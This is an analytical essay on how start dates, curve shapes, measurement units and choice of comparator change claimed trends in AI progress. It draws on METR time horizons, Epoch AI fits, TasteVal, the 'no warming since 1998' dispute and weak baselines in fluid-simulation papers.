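The team fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all others. A third allowed a single break at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upward smoothly, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

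Curves with more parameters nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged them by their forecasts. For the time horizon, the team first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of later ones. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time until the data ran out. The main score was the average error on models released within six months of the end of the fitted data, a window chosen in advance. This procedure, called expanding-window validation, penalises curves that follow noise, because they forecast poorly.

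Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML V2, compared with a single straight line from 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusions held when the team changed which models it counted. They also held when it converted releases to daily values to prevent a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress.

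A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in the trend. The measures that did show acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in other areas.

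This is good evidence that a fit starting in 2024 measures something real. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because developers also began to use more computing power when models answer, and more reinforcement learning in training, within the same few months. It does not establish an exact rate, because several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well on each measure.

The tasks themselves could explain part of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a model's horizon can grow from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement in the model. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range in 2023, at under 4 minutes on the newer suite, so fits that start then include some easy doublings. But growth stayed rapid beyond 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7,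 released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Those two points alone imply a doubling time of about 113 days, still far shorter than 196 days.

### Exponential growth, faster growth or an S-curve

The start date matters less if the analyst fits a curve that can bend, but the analyst must then choose the curve's shape. METR uses an exponential because it fit the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did.

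*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalyzes the newer suite using four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The linear shape corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, the quadratic and power-law shapes allow faster growth, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. The average forecast date for a 125-year horizon was July 2032 with the linear shape and December 2029 with the quadratic. The linear shape gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

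Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the earlier trend poorly. He guessed that only the linear shape and a slightly bent power law would fit the whole period well. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still scored about equally, but the series had a kink that no smooth curve followed well. Including the early data helps to rule out some curves if one process produced the whole series, but the kink is evidence against that.

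Epoch AI's result and this one conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different tests. The reanalysis scored how well each curve predicted individual results held out from the existing data, and it did not try a line with a break. Epoch AI scored forecasts of later models, which depend far more on the shape of the trend, and its best forecasts came from a fit with two lines. Both found that several faster-than-exponential curves remain plausible, so neither supports using a single curve to forecast several years ahead.

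Some researchers have argued that the trend is about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, posted in February 2026, proposed that METR's data follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. Its fitted curve had already passed that point. The paper also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability each improve at their own rate. It presented both the curve and the model as a challenge to confident exponential forecasts, but made no forecast of its own.

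The left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, and METR explains that small differences in such data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Later results also count against the hypothesis. The logistic curve, a standard sigmoid, reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. If the horizon in hours had reached that point with Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours, it could never have exceeded 10.7 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though with the wide interval already described, and the November update found continued exponential growth on some capabilities. Growth may still level off, but the data so far give no useful estimate of when.

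### Why a break chosen by eye needs a stricter test

A structural break is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. The classic test for one, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares a single line fitted to the whole series with separate lines fitted before and after a given date. The test's F statistic compares how much the separate lines reduce the squared errors with the squared errors that remain. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F has to be large before it counts as evidence of a break.

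The ordinary threshold for F assumes that the analyst fixed the date in advance. Picking the date where the line seems to bend is one of the data-dependent choices that Gelman and Loken describe, because it amounts to searching through the possible dates and keeping one with a large F. With 14 models and at least four on each side of the break, there are seven possible break dates. If the true trend is a single line and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across the seven tests is between 5% and 35%. It is below 35% because neighbouring splits share most of their data.

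To correct for this, the analyst calculates F at every allowed break date, takes the largest value, and compares it with the values that the same search produces when there is no break. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the large-sample thresholds for this test in 1993. When one coefficient may change and the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to nearly 9, which is equivalent to requiring an ordinary p-value below about 0.003.

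Andrews's thresholds do not cover a short series with a trend in it, so for AI models simulation is safer. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and measure the scatter around it.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series from that line, with the same release dates and the same scatter.
3. Search each artificial series for its best break and record the largest F.
4. Count how often those values exceed the largest F in the real data. That share is the corrected p-value.

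If the errors for successive models are correlated, perhaps because one company released several similar models, the artificial series need the same correlation. Otherwise a run of models above the trend line will look more surprising than it is.

The analyst also has to decide whether the two lines must meet at the break. If they must, only the slope can change; otherwise, the trend can also jump. A jump can look like acceleration if the analyst fits a single line across it. Epoch AI allowed for both changes by fitting separate lines for reasoning models, and it found both. Its validation guards against overfitting differently from a corrected break test, and Epoch AI describes its method for comparing the curves as approximate. But the split is far more convincing than a bend noticed in one chart, because it followed a known difference between models and the results agreed across three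 measures.

### The "no warming since 1998" dispute

Climate scientists argued publicly over the same problem for years. A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot. For well over a decade afterwards, people who doubted the evidence for climate change said there had been no warming since 1998.

A temperature trend that starts in 1998 begins with an unusually hot year, and the first and last years of a series affect its fitted slope most. The IPCC's 2013 assessment put warming from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05 °C per decade, compared with 0.12 °C from 1951 to 2012. It also gave 15-year trends of 0.13 °C per decade starting in 1995, 0.14 °C starting in 1996 and 0.07 °C starting in 1997. Moving the start from 1996 to 1998 therefore cut the measured warming rate by nearly two-thirds. A line fitted only from 1998 also begins well above the earlier trend,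 so the supposed pause in warming comes with a sudden jump in temperature, which its proponents seldom mentioned.

Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested whether the slowdown in global warming was real. They found that the data, including all the recent changes in short-term trends, were fully consistent with a steady warming trend since the 1970s plus random short-term variation. Claims of a significant slowdown had relied on faulty statistics, including tests that ignored how people had chosen the dates. By the same standard, the researchers judged that three consecutive record-hot years, 2014 to 2016, were not statistical evidence of acceleration either, although a trend ending there looked steeper.

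Finding no break does not prove that the rate stayed constant, since a moderate change is hard to detect in a short series. The evidence that AI progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a warming pause ever was. Under the newer suite, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the long-run figure, and the faster rate persisted in models released after researchers first noted it. A claim based on only the latest few models is much closer to the claim that warming paused after 1998.

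### A possible second break in late 2025

In November 2026, METR reported a possible new break in the trend in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the comparison is with the previous twelve months. The two baselines should give similar ratios if the earlier trend was straight, but readers still need to know which one METR used.

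The choice of models matters at least as much as the start date. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and that its rate did not change. The unreleased models in METR's report count against that reading because they continue the steeper line.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refitted the published AECI graph in several ways. A version with a jump at Mythos as well as a change in slope made the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another delayed the break by ten weeks, on the reasoning that researchers need time to make use of a better model, and gave 1.69 times. Both figures fall within METR's interval. dprkay's own view was that the current rate probably is about double, but that this is recent and the figure for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5.

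None of these fits can be decisive, since the break is about a year old and the points are few and noisy. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, although dprkay's two refits alone would indicate that it had not.

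## How the unit of measurement changes the trend

Plotting the same AI models against the same release dates can produce different trends if the vertical axes measure different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, curves upward. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two are essentially the same chart with a transformed axis. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon straightens most of the curve.

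Hours are an awkward unit for measuring capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, the gain between those two models would be larger than all previous progress.

### From test results to one time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, currently 228 in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

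METR then assigns each task a length. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, it relies on an expert's estimate.

The AI model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

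p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/0.8 − 1, which is ¼, so the 80% horizon is

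h × (¼)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 720 minutes and a slope (β) of 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of 720 × (¼)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 180 minutes. Two models can therefore tie at 12 hours on a chart of 50% horizons and differ by a factor of 2.5 on a chart of 80% horizons.

If every model had the same slope, the 50% and 80% horizons would always differ by the same factor and would have the same doubling time. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. But the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon in Kwa and colleagues' original work and is about ten times as long for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 has gained about one fewer doubling on the 80% measure.

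The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, explained that the present tasks cannot be used to fit horizons at such high success rates. Measuring them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

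A model can also succeed every time at some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How modelling choices move one horizon

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR re-estimated the horizons under other reasonable choices. The estimate for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper end of the task suite, changed the most.

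| How Barry estimated Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is a test rather than a serious alternative. Barry changed the model's failures on easy tasks to successes, yet its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, to nine hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the curve, which then crosses 80% at shorter task lengths and 50% at longer ones than it would without them. Because the curve has only two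 parameters, success at one end of the task range affects the estimate at the other.

Barry tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

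About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of open-ended machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

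Errors in task lengths are a less visible problem. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When lengths are noisy, the tasks that look longest are likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, he added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain left Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from unchanged to 150% higher. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

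Most of these results stay inside METR's very wide confidence intervals. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice of method, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The type of task that happens to be common at a given length often changes the results by a factor of two in either direction.

Correcting a model's horizon can change the trend much less than it changes the horizon itself. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time calculated from these two models alone is 141 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5 hours 20 minutes and GPT-4's is unchanged, the doubling time is 168 days. The horizon falls by more than half, but the doubling time is only a fifth longer because the two models are so far apart in time. For models released a few months apart, the same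 correction could remove most of the apparent progress.

### Whose working time the axis shows

The hours on METR's axis come from the times particular people took to finish tasks, so they depend on how those times are averaged. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is two and a half. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean throughout would lengthen METR's task times by about 25%.

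METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, so including these people would raise the time estimates further. Faster participants would lower the estimates; METR's have about five years of relevant experience on average, and Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be quicker. METR compares its participants to new hires or freelancers because they start without knowing the project, and says that its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who already knew it.

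Like the uniform errors discussed earlier, most of these choices would change the level of the trend but not its doubling time. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out a possible exception. METR had to estimate the lengths of most of the longer tasks, and if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Changing the kind of task has a far larger effect on the level of the time horizon. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Growth was exponential in those fields too. Claims like "AI can do four-hour tasks" therefore need to specify the kind of task, even where claims of exponential growth do not.

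### Why equal multiples need not mean equal progress

On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Treating the two as equal progress assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR makes the same assumption in its standard curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested it in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They borrowed from item-response theory, which designers of exams use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

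α − β·f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method requires f to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier, and used the same f for every system.

Their fitted curve is close to straight except for the near-flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of human time outside that stretch and by a tenth of a unit inside it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings, but the first requires 0.33 units of extra ability and the second requires 3.3. The two rises look the same size on METR's chart, even though the second requires ten times the improvement.

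The flat stretch seems to be a real feature of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian hid some task families, predicted the results on them, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models had better average scores than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

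Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they stretched and shifted their ability estimates to fit METR's axis, the results almost exactly reproduced METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability better than task length in hours. The match depends on f being nearly straight overall. Nobody yet knows its shape beyond 30 hours, the upper limit of the current tasks, and a new flat or steep stretch could make progress look faster or slower with no change in the models.

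This problem is worse for benchmark percentages. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, but the same gain could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from one new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. The essay describes time horizons as a more natural unit. Lewis is less hopeful about all such measures, because running speed has a good unit but still doesn't provide a scale of footballing ability.

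A scale needs equal steps to support the claim that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that capability in some general sense has accelerated, but not to rank two models or forecast the horizon itself.

### Horizons measured against human success rates

People also fail more often as tasks get longer. The success rate of METR's human participants fell to 50% on 98-minute tasks, and the fitted curve puts it at 22% on 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 post, argues that a fixed 50% standard is the wrong test of human-level ability. It proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. The AI is more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than this.

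On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon of the same models. METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, for which the new measure gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

The arithmetic explains why. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line, a − b·log₂ t, as tasks get longer. Two such lines cross where

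log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

The slope b was 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (an earlier OpenAI model), 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. For Opus 4.5, the numerator was about 0.76. Dividing it by the 0.02 gap between Opus 4.5's slope and people's puts the crossing point 38 doublings above one minute, at hundreds of billions of minutes. There, both curves predict success about once in 200,000 attempts, on tasks far longer than any METR has tested. If Opus 4.5's slope had been 0.41, the crossing point would have been about 73 years.

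Changing the human curve has just as drastic an effect. METR thinks its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks, which would make them a weak baseline. The post therefore also includes a stronger human baseline, with 50% success at 16 hours.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's fitted curve | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
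| 50%, assumed | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

The stronger baseline reduces Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of about 12 billion, making it shorter than the older model's. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and calls for better human data.

One commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from surprisingly poor performance on some easier tasks. Barry's test shows how that can happen, because failures on short tasks flatten the model's curve, so it crosses the human curve later. The post confirms that Opus 4.5 gained almost entirely from its flatter slope and was slightly worse than earlier models on the shortest tasks. The measure addresses a good question, arguably one closer to what people mean by "human-level" than a fixed 50% threshold. But calculating it means dividing by the difference between two noisy slopes, so the result becomes least reliable as AI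 approaches the human curve.

### Computing power saved and score gained

A single recent experiment shows two different trends when its results are measured in two different units. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, using eight research problems. Each model described its experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Human experts worked under the same limits, and the best expert result on each problem was the standard for comparison.

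Jaffe and Sherburn calculated two measures from the same runs. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
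|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months).

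Diminishing returns probably explain most of the difference. Scores tend to rise quickly at the start of a research project and slowly near the end, so the last small improvement can use up much of the budget. A model that reaches the expert's final score in half the time has saved 20 hours, but spending those hours may improve its result only a little. The table fits this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose roughly tenfold and the performance multiplier threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 63%.

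The performance multiplier also depends on which score is treated as zero. Suppose the weak solution scores 60 points on some test, the expert 80 and the model 82.8. The model is 14% better than the expert when measured from the weak solution's score, but only 3.5% better when measured from zero points. Jaffe and Sherburn had good reason to start from the weak solution, since anyone can match it, but a different starting point would have changed the growth rate.

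To check how much their analysis choices mattered, they then tested both trends for a break with the search-and-simulation method described earlier. The compute multiplier had a clear break at the release of GPT-5.2 (p < 0.001). The performance multiplier's best candidate for a break fell on the same date but was not significant (p = 0.12), so there may have been a modest acceleration that eight tasks were too few to detect.

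For the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn tested the trend's sensitivity by changing one choice at a time and resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times for each change. The changes included comparing every model directly with the experts instead of through intermediate models, forcing the two trend lines to meet at the break, and dropping the two newest models. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months throughout. Dropping the two newest models left a break in 82% of the resampled series, compared with at least 91% under every other change. For the performance multiplier, the median doubling time stayed between 11.9 and 14.7 months. The choice of measure therefore changes the doubling time far more than any other choice they tested.

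They also recalculated everything as if the runs had stopped early. With shorter budgets, the compute multiplier's doubling time grew longer, while the performance multiplier's fell from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 10.5 months at 5 hours. The two doubling times moved closer together, as diminishing returns would predict, because scores are still climbing steeply early in a run.

These checks cannot show whether eight tidy problems on a single chip resemble research at a leading AI company. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, both models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half. This would mean lower multipliers but not necessarily a different growth rate, though two models and four problems are weak evidence about a growth rate.

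The compute multiplier measures how much further a fixed stock of chips will go, while the performance multiplier measures how much better the finished result will be. The claim that "AI's research ability doubles every three months" is accurate if it refers to compute but misleading if it refers to the quality of the result.

### Accuracy, error rates and gaps between models

Accuracy can make an improvement look smaller than error rate does. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy gains one percentage point, or about 1% in relative terms, but its error rate halves, from 2% to 1%. A chart of accuracy flattens as it nears 100%, while the error rate on a logarithmic axis can keep falling in a straight line.

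For long tasks, the error rate is often the more useful figure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show why with a simple model in which a task consists of n independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If each step has an error rate ε, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting that to one half gives the longest task the AI can finish half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

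If steps succeed or fail independently, an agent with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy, that length doubles to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is ten times longer again. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their steps are not independent, but this model shows how the time horizon can keep doubling while a benchmark score is already close to 100%.

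Fogelson and colleagues focused on the gap between the leading AI companies and developers with less money. They assumed that the leader kept spending exponentially more on computing power, while the follower spent a fixed amount and improved only through better chips and algorithms that everyone shared. They proved that if a measure has an upper limit and never falls as computing power grows, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, because both developers approach the same limit. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap lasts and may widen forever, unless the measure grows extraordinarily slowly.

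To illustrate this, they assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower moves along this same trend at 55% of the leader's speed from the release of GPT-4. Their published formulas give these results.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Gap in horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 42 minutes | 22 points |
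| 4 | 11.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 10 hours | 33 points |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 68 hours | 14,200 hours | 3 points |

For the same two developers on the same trend, the gap in time horizon grows more than a thousandfold between years four and ten, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks nearly disappears. The success gap widens before it narrows, so a few years of data could suggest a permanent lead even on a capped measure. Fogelson and colleagues call the results stylized estimates, not forecasts, and the year-ten horizons are far beyond what METR can measure.

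Which gap matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and will eventually see little reason to pay for the leading model. The other wants the AI to run unattended for as long as possible and will always see a reason to pay for it. A similar distinction applies when governments restrict a rival's access to chips. Restrictions only delay the rival if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as reliably guiding a novice through a step in making a biological weapon, but they can preserve a lasting lead if the danger lies in having the strongest system.

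## How the choice of comparator changes claimed gains

"Better", "cheaper" and "more efficient" are comparisons, but short claims often give only the AI result. Suppose an AI program solves a problem in one second, an older program takes 100 seconds, and the best conventional program takes half a second. The AI program is 100 times faster than the older program but takes twice as long as the best conventional one. A speed-up is the comparator's time divided by the AI's time, so a comparator that is ten times faster makes the speed-up ten times smaller.

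### Rival methods

Engineers describe the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which relate quantities such as pressure to their rates of change in space and time. Conventional programs solve these equations approximately, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that compared the two approaches on fluid-related equations. They found 82 from before April 2023, of which 76 claimed that machine learning did better. Sixty of those 76 papers, or 79%, compared it with a weak conventional method. Two more may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison.

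McGreivy and Hakim used two rules to judge whether a comparison was fair. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Conventional programs can trade accuracy for speed. Halving the resolution of a two-dimensional simulation often cuts the work about eightfold, because the grid has a quarter as many cells and the program can take time steps twice as long. Some papers timed a very accurate conventional program against a less accurate neural network. By that standard, running the same conventional program at a lower resolution could also count as a large speedup. The second rule is to compare against an efficient conventional method, because the best one for a given equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

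McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods. Five of the results were as follows.

| Equation | Neural network's speed in the original paper | Its speed against a stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), one paper | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, another paper | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
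| Burgers' (a simplified fluid model) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger method beat the neural network in seven of the ten cases. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so they are not a random sample. The 79% figure covers a whole literature, but that literature is narrow and excludes weather and climate models. The figure also predates recent AI systems. McGreivy and Hakim did not count a comparison as weak when they were unsure, so the true share may be higher.

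Selective reporting also made the results look better. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a conventional method, 61 mentioned relative speed or cost in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on a neural-network technique that specialists know is slower than conventional methods, and only five mentioned this slowness in the abstract. Three papers reported a comparison with a weak method in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger method later in the paper.

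The problem also occurs outside physics. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) found that several papers on machine learning in medicine had left out strong comparators or had none, which can hide cases where a complex model predicts no better than a simple one.

Someone choosing a program to run should compare the AI with the fastest known method that is accurate enough. That comparison should include the computation used to generate the AI's training data and train it, which comparisons of running time leave out. A researcher who wants to know whether a new neural network improves on earlier ones should compare it with them. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that papers report both comparisons.

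### People

Claims of "human-level" AI are even harder to interpret, because people vary far more than copies of a program do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite work by K. Wei and co-authors when they note that AI developers may claim a score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Their reporting standard, which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to describe:

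- who the participants were and how the developer recruited them;
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- how the developer got them to perform at their best.

A developer with no human comparison group should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

Seemingly minor details of how people are tested can change the human score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, lists the participant pool, motivation, time limit and interface as sources of variation. The only official human scores on the private tasks in the first version of that test came from two people, who got 97% and 98%.

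Researchers also define the human standard in different ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TASE* (2025), a language test, used three university-educated native speakers per language and called their performance a gold standard. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt at each task.

The effect of such choices is easy to calculate. Suppose people's test scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an AI model scores 70.

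| Human comparator | Expected human score | The model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60.0 | 10.0 points better |
| 80th percentile | 68.4 | 1.6 points better |
| Best of 3 people | 68.5 | 1.5 points better |
| Best of 10 people | 75.4 | 5.4 points worse |
| Best of 20 people | 78.7 | 8.7 points worse |

The expected top score in a group rises as more people are recruited, even if they are no more skilled. A percentile avoids this, but it can still mislead if researchers calculate it separately for each problem. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each. It chose this measure because many low scores seemed to reflect a lack of effort, and it describes the result as an average engaged person. But if everyone had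 a 60% chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem, the 80th-percentile attempt would nearly always be a pass. The composite human would score close to 100%, even though each real person's expected score would be 60%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of interactive game-like environments, each tried by ten members of the public. At each level, it ranks the people who finished by how few actions they used and takes the upper-median finisher as the standard. When only four or five of the ten finish, the standard is the third most efficient player. This is a sensible way to measure how efficiently a capable person plays, but it sets a higher bar than the typical member of the public would.

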